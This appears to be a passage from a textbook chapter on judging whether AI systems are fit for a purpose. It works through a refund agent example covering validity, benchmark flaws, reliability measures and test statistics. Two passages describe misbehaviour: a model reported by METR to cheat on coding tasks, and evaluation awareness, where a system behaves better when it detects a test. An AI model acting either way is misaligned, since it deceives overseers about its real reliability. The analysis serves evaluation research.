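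The most direct test is to use the model as intended and see how often it succeeds. Sometimes that is impossible or too dangerous. For example, scientists shouldn't wait for a nuclear accident to test whether a simulation correctly predicts where the radioactive material will go. They can test the simulation on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are only weak evidence. The refund company has a milder version of this problem, because its records come from a period when employees approved every payment.

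Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding for climate models, because scientists often cannot tell whether a model predicts long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. He would rather ask whether a model's results are real possibilities, which roughly means that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker answers that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. Companies can also consider an easier purpose. If the managers can't show that the agent is fit to pay refunds alone, they can ask whether it is fit to draft payments for employees to approve.

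Another objection is that the view calls an excellent model inadequate when a careless user gets bad results from it, which seems odd. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method or the circumstances. Other critics think the view is too narrow for pure science or neglects accuracy. Parker replies that accurate representation can itself be a purpose, and that accurate models are often, though not always, the best tools.

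I find these replies convincing as far as they go, but they leave a practical difficulty.

Evaluators usually have several kinds of evidence but rarely explain how they combine them. Parker notes that Haasnoot and colleagues declared their model fit for purpose after answering yes to a series of questions, without explaining why those answers were enough.

### Simplifications that are true enough

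Like a model, a description of a decision-maker's situation can be false and still adequate. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that understanding a topic means being committed to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports further inferences. She allows some parts of it to be false if they are "true enough". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to decisions about deploying advanced AI. It calls such parts "felicitous falsehoods", deliberate inaccuracies that help people see a structure or a risk they would otherwise miss.

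People adopt a useful assumption for the sake of reasoning, and unlike a felicitous falsehood, it may turn out to be true. The refund managers might assume, perhaps correctly, that fraudsters will take a month to notice that humans no longer approve refunds. But when the managers treat the agent as either dependable or not, they know that real agents vary by degrees. The simplification is useful because it shows how the decision depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

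Barrett and colleagues propose that people who justify a deployment should look for these falsehoods and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. The decision-maker should also be able to notice when one of them is "doing too much work", and should record what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They found that the method could be applied to two scenarios, but they did not try out the tests they had devised for decision-makers, so it is too early to say whether the method improves decisions.

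The refund managers can check their simplification by adding a third possibility, a mediocre agent that loses 100 (in thousands of dollars). If they move 0.05 of probability from "dependable" to "mediocre", the average result of relying on the agent falls from 30 to 0.85 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 20, which is still better than keeping human approval. The average falls to zero if they move 0.15, so the simpler table is true enough unless the probability of a mediocre agent is higher than that.

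### How values enter through the purpose

Whether a claim is true enough depends on the purpose, and people choose purposes partly for ethical and practical reasons. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use this to clarify the argument between Rudner and Jeffrey. They call Rudner's claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective a plain hypothesis, because it does not mention a use. They replace it with one hypothesis that the claim is adequate for making trouser belts and another that it is adequate for making seat belts. A scientist can accept the first and reject the second without seeming to contradict herself. Jeffrey's laboratory could do the same for the child and the monkey.

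Lusk and Elliott also discuss a faster method that California tested for assessing toxic chemicals. It made slightly more errors than the standard method, in both directions, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment. In 2014, Elliott and McKaughan argued that practical values can sometimes take priority over accuracy in such cases. Lusk and Elliott think it is clearer to say that effective regulation has several requirements, including accuracy, speed and predictability, and that a method has to meet all of them. A very accurate method that treated every chemical differently could fail because it was slow and manufacturers could not predict its results.

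This approach suits a division of labor in which managers state the purpose and requirements and analysts find out whether the agent meets them. However, Lusk and Elliott acknowledge that critics may see the same value judgements returning when somebody decides whether a hypothesis about adequacy has enough support. The stated purpose may also be a bad one. If the company defines the agent's purpose as reducing total payouts, an agent that wrongly refuses honest customers could be adequate for that purpose. People affected by a system therefore have reason to question its stated purpose as well as the evidence that it works.

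### When the maker does not know the users

The adequacy-for-purpose view assumes that somebody knows the purpose. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, extend the view from models to data, which scientists often reuse for purposes the original collectors never considered. For example, the amount of water in a rain gauge depends on both rainfall and wind, so a meteorologist could use it to learn about either. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes.

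Developers of general-purpose AI models face a similar separation. The same model may write software, summarize medical notes and handle refunds, and its developer cannot test or even list every use. When the developer calls the model "reliable", nobody can judge whether it is reliable enough without knowing the use, so to that extent the challenge applies.

But it does not show that adequacy is the wrong standard, because the refund company does know its purpose. Mukundan and colleagues propose that the provider supply evidence about a system's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organization deploying it justify the particular use. Parker also allows evaluators to study a model's accuracy in various respects before they have a purpose, so that they can judge its adequacy later. A developer can help them do so by publishing its test conditions along with the scores.

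Dividing the work this way has limits. The refund company may be unable to find out whether test problems appeared in the model's training data, and it may lack the money or skill to run good tests. The developer also has to make some decisions before it knows the users, such as whether to release the model. For those decisions it has to consider broad classes of use, including misuse. Wallis's challenge is therefore strongest against general claims of quality, and weaker where somebody can name the decision a claim has to support.

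### From a test result to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out a procedure for getting from a test result to a claim. They are concerned with benchmarks, standard sets of problems on which developers compare their models, and they borrow from the theory of psychological testing. A score on its own measures performance on a particular dataset. It supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, which they write as:

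M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for the assumptions, and I is the inference being drawn. Even the modest inference that a model will do equally well on new problems of the same kind needs assumptions. It is justified if the test problems were not used to build the model, they are independent samples from the same source as the new problems, and there are many of them. Wider inferences need more assumptions. For instance, researchers found that many models predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. Before concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, they would have to rule out other explanations, such as a small sample or missing information.

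The procedure has four steps, which apply just as well to other kinds of evidence:

1. State the claim precisely, including the use, the users and the operating conditions.
2. List what must be true for the evidence to support that claim.
3. Look for evidence for and against each item on the list.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

The second step is the hardest, because people easily overlook assumptions they have never had to question. Checking three kinds of validity helps to find them. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. External validity is whether the finding also holds for the people, place and time to which someone wants to apply it.

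Mukundan and colleagues discuss a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. The employer plans to reject applicants with low scores automatically, and its managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The system has predicted well for past employees, but its scores lack construct validity as a measure of diligence, because people leave jobs over working conditions and better offers. External validity is doubtful because the employer has no data on how long the applicants it rejected in the past would have stayed. Even an accurate forecast for every applicant would not show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment, because that is a claim about the effect of a policy.

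Internal validity can fail when the analysis leaves something out. Suppose a university predicts students' performance from test scores, X₁, and ignores the quality of their schools, X₂. If β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients in a model that includes both, and b₁ is the coefficient on test scores when the university leaves schools out, then:

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.5 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.4 (invented figures), then b₁ is 0.5, and 40% of the apparent effect of test scores reflects schooling. The forecasts may still be useful, but the university would be wrong to treat a low score simply as a sign that a student has little capacity to learn.

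Construct validity is often achievable. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors have a clear definition of the disease, and its signs are visible in the photographs. If the software agrees well with specialists, that is evidence that it detects the disease, although using it to decide on treatment would need further evidence.

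### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" whenever a claim produced by an AI system will seriously affect people. It sets out the claim, what could undermine it, why the evidence applies in this setting and how much reliance the evidence justifies. It also names who must answer a challenge and who can suspend the system, and lists the changes that would require a new assessment. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, shown here with examples from the refund company:

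| Finding | Response | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The agent understands our customers" |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or wait | "The agent pays correctly when nobody checks" |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The agent drafts payments for employees to approve |
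| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend its use and reconsider past decisions | Many customers flagged as dishonest prove to be honest |

In the hiring case, the employer should stop describing low scores as poor diligence and should not reject applicants automatically. It could run a supervised trial or compare the scores with results from a work-related test. Mukundan and colleagues add that human methods need the same scrutiny. This is fair, because an interview may not measure diligence either. They present the Validity Case as a proposal that still needs testing, and warn that a completed template proves nothing by itself. The main advantage of the Validity Case over a general demand for accuracy is that it links each weakness in the evidence to a limit on what the institution may do.

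### Benchmark scores that did not support the claim

A benchmark score can easily fail to support the claim people base on it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests accept or reject it. Many people treated the scores as a measure of how well models write software. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, because flawed tests are probably more common among the problems that models fail.

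OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure raises it, so adding a fixed amount can't correct the scores. The scores still show how many of these problems a model passed, but a small difference between two models is poor evidence that one is the better programmer. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was broken too, so a newer benchmark that replaces a discredited one still needs to be checked.

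A sound test can also yield very different scores depending on how people run it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the information a model has available as it works.

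Each score supports a different claim. The 62.7% score supports comparisons between Astra and other companies' models, because the standard harness does not depend on the provider. The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, combined with OpenAI's features, can solve almost all of these puzzles. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of that combination. A company that plans to use the same features may reasonably care more about the higher score, if its tasks resemble the puzzles. Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, and the foundation said it was not claiming this. Showing it would require evidence that success on these puzzles goes with success on most other intellectual tasks.

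### Checking the refund agent's evidence

The refund company's claim is that its agent, working without human approval, will pay what the written policy allows over the next six months. Its evidence is the record of the agent's proposals while employees approved each one. Suppose the managers list four things that must be true for the record to support the claim, and estimate how likely each one is:

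| What must be true | How to check | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The payments marked "correct" followed the policy (construct validity) | Ask a second team to mark a sample again | 0.95 |
| Nobody corrected the agent's proposals before they entered the record (internal validity) | Compare the record with the original logs | 0.98 |
| Future requests will resemble past ones (external validity) | Look at busy seasons and new products | 0.95 |
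| Customers will behave the same without human approval (external validity) | Stop mentioning human approval to some customers, but keep checking their payments | 0.90 |

If the four assumptions are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.80. Suppose the analysts assumed all four were true when they estimated a 0.9 chance that the agent is dependable, and the managers would put that chance at only 0.5 if any were false. The overall probability is then 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.82. This is below the threshold of 0.86, so the company should keep human approval for now.

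The company should start by checking customers' behavior, the weakest item. But even if a good result raised its chance from 0.90 to 0.99, the overall probability would rise only to about 0.85. The company would also have to strengthen the evidence for another item, for instance by having a second team re-mark the sample. Meanwhile, it could limit the claim to small refunds. Their threshold was 0.63, so if the same estimates hold for them, the current probability of 0.82 is more than enough to let the agent issue them on its own.

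## Measuring reliability and what a run of tests proves

The refund company needs its agent to pay 99% of refunds correctly. That figure is an average, and two agents with the same average can differ in ways that matter a lot to the company. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function under stated operating conditions. It depends on how often the system fails, which requests it fails on, whether anyone can predict the failures, and how much harm they do.

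### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each handle 80% of requests correctly. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of success on every request. The other is steady and always succeeds on 80% of the requests but always fails on the remaining 20%, which might be all the requests for partial refunds.

If the company gives the erratic agent the same request five times, the agent has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five right. The steady agent gets all five right on 80% of requests and all five wrong on the other 20%. Developers sometimes report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. By that measure, the erratic agent scores more than 99.9% and the steady agent still scores 80%, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

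Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two agents. They call it outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and the steady agent scores 1.

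An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. But companies can deal with consistent failures more easily. The refund company could have employees handle partial refunds and leave everything else to the steady agent. It couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which would also pay one customer and refuse another in the same circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this could damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Dishonest customers could also benefit by resubmitting false claims. If the erratic agent wrongly approves a false claim 20% of the time, someone who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting paid at least once.

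A fraudster who finds a story that works on the steady agent can use it every time. A company that relies on such an agent therefore has to find the agent's failures before customers do.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long looked beyond average performance. It covers an agent's outcomes, the actions it takes and the resources it uses. An agent that takes different steps each time is harder to audit, even if it reaches the right answer, and one that costs fifty times as much on some runs as on others is hard to budget for.

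Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change in ways that should not affect the answer. Evaluators can reword the instructions, change the format of the data or make the agent's tools fail occasionally. They then divide the agent's success rate under the changed conditions by its ordinary success rate, and cap the result at 1. If the refund agent succeeds on 80% of requests as customers usually write them but only 60% of reworded ones, its robustness to wording is 0.75. The company learns little about fraud from this score, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks by people trying to make the agent fail.

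The third dimension, predictability, concerns whether an agent's stated confidence helps people tell its successes from its failures. Its two parts are calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure discrimination, evaluators pair every success with every failure and calculate how often the success had the higher confidence. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request, and is right on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If the agent discriminates well, the refund company could have employees check only the payments it is least sure about. Rabanser and colleagues combine calibration and discrimination in a Brier score, a measure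 of accuracy also used for forecasts.

Safety, in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues give the word, means that an agent's failures do limited harm. Two file-management agents could both succeed 80% of the time, while one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other occasionally deletes shared documents for good. The safety score is:

1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does)

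Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate violation and 1 for a severe violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs. The refund company should therefore count severe violations separately. It should also limit the damage where it can, for instance by having the payment software reject any refund above a fixed amount.

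### How reliable current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers, changes their bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

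Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also wrote five rewordings of each task, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of the data and asked each agent, once it had finished, how confident it was. They used another language model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

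Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when somebody reworded the task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is what the refund company is worried about.

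These results are good evidence against inferring reliability from accuracy, but weaker evidence about reliability in any particular use. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 tasks in τ-bench, a single task changes a model's success rate by almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one software setup per benchmark, that the model judging violations can make mistakes, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Where they could, they turned off the random variation that developers usually allow in a model's output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

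Five runs per task are also too few to measure consistency precisely, and they tend to make agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task, its true consistency score is 0.36, but five runs will give a score of 0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5, or about 0.49, on average. A company that tests its own agent should run each request more than five times, at least for the kinds of request that matter most.

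An agent that never fails is automatically consistent and can safely report complete confidence, so one might object that these measures will stop mattering as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. For consistency, the objection is stronger than they allow. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have a consistency of at least 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little at that level. Severity and robustness still matter, because the remaining 1% could include the most serious mistakes, and because a 99% success rate on one set of requests may drop when customers word their requests differently.

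Whether an agent is reliable enough also depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The refund company's employees currently catch many of the agent's mistakes, but nobody would catch them if the company removed the approval step.

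### How the required success rate changes the result

The effect of demanding a higher success rate is easy to underestimate. One popular measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It is not how long the agent can keep working. The nonprofit METR, which produces these estimates, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

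A company that heard only this figure might think the agent could take over tasks that occupy an employee for two or three hours. But it would fail about half of them. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it reported that models' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is a fifth of it, the probability of success on a task of length t is:

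1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.86)

For a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, the curve gives:

| Success rate the company needs | Longest task that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 47 seconds |

These figures only illustrate the shape of the curve, and METR did not measure the last two. The 99% figure is especially uncertain because a few badly written tasks could change it a lot. Still, the same agent can look ready to do half a morning's work or hardly any, depending on how often the company needs it to succeed.

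The definition of success can matter just as much. METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

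The interval is so wide because METR had to throw away data from several of its longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so how the model compares with its competitors also depends on the scoring rule.

Companies that want to use the model have good reason to count cheating as failure, because a program that exploits a loophole in the test does not do the job they need. But an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded if it had followed the rules, so as estimates of what the model can do, 11.3 hours could be too low and 270 hours could be much too high.

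### What a clean run of tests proves

The simplest result to interpret is a run of tests without any failures. It still proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose an agent fails on each request with probability p, and that each result is independent of the others. The probability that it handles n requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, choose a confidence level c, set this probability equal to 1 − c, and solve for p:

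(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many tests. The refund company would need about 300 tests without a failure to support its target of 99%, or 473 tests if one failed.

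*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses earlier work showing that, after the company fixes whatever caused the failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference than to start counting again from zero. If the company restarts the count after every failure, an agent that is not good enough will eventually produce a clean run by luck.

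Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at supermarket self-checkouts. Selling alcohol to a child is a legal problem, whereas stopping an adult only takes up a shop assistant's time. They adjust the software until it stops every child in the test, then measure how many adults it lets through. Eliminating the serious error in this way can make the less serious one more common. In a simulation with 600 children, the software had to stop anyone it estimated to be younger than 26.9, so 29% of the adults needed a manual check.

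Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the formula as a rule of thumb, because some children look much older than others and so the chance of failure varies from child to child. They also warn that their results could be too optimistic, because they choose the cut-off age after seeing the test. The refund company would have the same problem if it adjusted the agent's settings until the agent handled a set of old fraud cases correctly, then cited those cases as proof that the agent stops fraud. It would need to test the agent on new cases to show that.

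The company also has to define a failure before it starts counting them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that passed every refund request to an employee would then have a perfect record, so the company should also report how many cases the agent handles itself.

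### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

The word "confidence" is misleading here. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence in a limit usually means that software whose true failure rate is above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. That figure doesn't measure how likely the company's own agent is to have a failure rate above the limit, which the managers need to know to compare with their evidence threshold of 0.86.

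To get that probability, the managers have to combine the test results with what they believed beforehand, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose an agent fails on either 0.5% or 5% of requests. It has a 74% chance of passing all 59 tests if the lower rate is the true one, and a 5% chance if the higher rate is. If the managers thought the two rates equally likely before the tests, they should now be 94% sure of the lower one. If they had given the lower rate only a 10% chance, perhaps because similar products had disappointed them, they should now be 63% sure of it. Only the first probability is above the threshold, even though the test results are the same.

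A common way to avoid choosing a starting point is to treat every possible failure rate as equally likely. After k successes and no failures, the probability that the next m requests will also succeed is then:

(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

After 4,602 straight successes, there is a 99% chance that the next 46 requests will all go well, but only an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will. Unless people have other reasons to trust the system, a clean record gives only about even odds of another clean record of the same length.

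### When the required failure rate is too low to test

Some purposes require a failure rate too low for anyone to confirm by testing. Aviation's target, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula for clean runs, showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. Any change to the design during that time could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

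Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of even odds, an assessor who knows only the test record would need to see a billion hours without failure before she could give even a 50% chance to another billion.

Less extreme targets are testable. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the software-based system for shutting down the reactor had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands, according to Salako and Zhao. A separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the formula gives about 4,600 tests without a failure for the software and 46,000 for the hardwired system, which is a lot of testing but possible.

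Engineers who need something much safer also rely on other evidence, such as analysis of the design and experience with similar systems, and they add backups. If three devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. That calculation is much less convincing for AI systems. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents built on the same model often failed together, and the researchers conclude that people can't simply multiply the agents' separate failure rates.

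The refund company would make this mistake if it asked a second copy of its agent to check the first. Suppose each copy is wrong on 2% of requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.04%. But if the second copy repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 1%, 25 times as often. A different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that compares each refund with the original payment, would be less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

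### Unrepresentative and correlated tests

The results also depend on which requests the company includes in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of image software that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. If the developer had promised 90%, the two testers would disagree about whether it had kept its promise, even though both had measured correctly. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

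Wiesbrock concludes that test cases should appear in the same proportions as in real use, or that testers should weight the results to match. Weighting is better for the refund company, because a test with realistic proportions would contain hardly any fraud, and the company would learn little about the requests that could cost it the most. It can include many more fraudulent requests than it normally gets, report their results separately, and weight them to match real use when it calculates the overall success rate.

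Tests that resemble each other can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the company writes 30 false stories and makes ten versions of each by changing the names and amounts. If the agent handles all the versions of a story in the same way, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30. The upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures is then about 10% instead of 1%.

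Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe other reasons why failures cluster. An error may corrupt the software's internal state, so that it fails again on the next task, or a vehicle may drive into bad weather that causes one mistake after another. They use a model with two quantities, the overall failure rate, x, and the probability that another failure follows a failure, λ. The results are independent when λ equals x, and failures cluster when λ is larger. The probability of n tests without a failure is:

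(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If the refund agent fails on 1% of requests and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 300 tests is about 5%. If λ is 0.9, and failures therefore come in long bursts, the chance rises to 73%, because all 300 tests may fall between two bursts. If λ is 1, the chance is 99% however many tests the company runs, so a clean record would be almost worthless as evidence even though every test was genuine.

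Spreading the tests over several months and many kinds of request makes it less likely that they all miss the same burst. The company can't be sure this is enough, so it also needs a way to account for the remaining doubt.

### Reasoning from the least favorable assumptions

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs about the failure rate that she can justify before the tests. She then considers every set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of these sets would give her after the tests. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires her to say beforehand how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and a convenient guess can make the result look too good.

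Suppose the refund company is assessing a new version of its agent. The analysts can justify only the belief that there is a 75% chance that it fails on no more than 0.1% of requests. The company needs the failure rate to be below 1%. The least favorable assumptions are that the agent fails on exactly 0.1% of requests if the analysts' favorable belief is right, and on just over 1% if it is wrong, because that makes the good and bad agents as hard to tell apart as possible. If the test results are independent, the analysts' confidence after n clean tests is:

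0.75 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.99ⁿ)

Now suppose the analysts also admit a 5% chance that failures cluster completely. The least favorable possibility is that the agent is one of the bad ones and the tests happen to miss its failures. This changes the result dramatically:

| Clean tests | Confidence if results are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
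| 300 | 98% | 90% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

Another 2,700 successes can make people less confident in an agent, because even one that fails only once in 1,000 requests would probably fail at least once in 3,000. A clean record is therefore a little suspicious. The test requests may have been too easy, or the people marking the answers may have overlooked mistakes. Salako and Zhao give both explanations for why confidence can eventually fall. They also show that a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than none, because they prove that the test can reveal failures.

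The fall is partly due to the method's pessimistic assumption that the good agent is only just good enough to satisfy the analysts' belief. If there were a real chance that the agent never fails, a long clean record would be much less surprising, and Salako and Zhao find that confidence then keeps rising, though not all the way to certainty. This could be true of a simple shutdown system. They do not expect it of the machine-learning software in self-driving cars, and it is hard to believe of a refund agent.

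The company should treat the 43% as a warning that its decision now depends on the quality of the tests, not as the true probability that its agent is good enough. Running more of the same tests would waste money. The analysts could instead have a second team re-mark the answers, or add some deliberately wrong answers to see whether the markers notice. If these checks go well, the analysts can justify less doubt about the tests, and therefore more confidence in the agent from the same results.

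An assessor who makes cautious assumptions needs more tests, even if she has no doubt that the tests are independent. If she considers every failure rate equally likely before testing, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 requests will succeed. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many she would need if she made only part of that assumption and took the least favorable case for the rest. In one version she needed 46,861, about ten times as many. They accept that her prior beliefs will strongly influence the result when failure rates are extremely low. The conservative method shows how much of the final confidence comes from the tests and how much comes from assumptions, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

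### When a model can recognize a test

An AI system may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Artificial requests may be tidier than real ones, for example, or refer to customers who don't exist. If the system is more careful when it notices such signs, its test results will overstate how well it does in ordinary use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training could have rewarded careful behavior in situations that look like tests.

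This weakens the evidence much as completely clustered failures do. Every test result in this chapter is useful only because a bad agent is less likely than a good one to pass, but an agent that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test will pass whether it is good or bad. If the company's managers think there is a 5% chance that their agent is like this, no number of clean results from recognizable tests can lower that chance. A larger test could even make matters worse by giving the managers more unearned confidence.

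The best remedy is to collect evidence where nothing reveals to the system that it is being tested. The refund company can check a random sample of real payments after the agent has made its decision, provided that nothing in the requests reveals which payments it will check. If the error rate in that sample differs greatly from the rate in its prepared tests, the company has reason to distrust the tests, whatever caused the difference. This is harder for dangerous capabilities because nobody can safely wait to see what happens in ordinary use, so evaluators need evidence beyond the system's behavior in tests.

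### What the refund agent's record supports

Suppose the company's second team re-marks 3,000 ordinary requests and all 20 known attempts at fraud from the past few months, and finds that the agent got every one right. Taken together, these 3,020 successes seem to put the failure rate below 0.1%, far better than the company's 1% target. Separating the two kinds of request gives a different picture:

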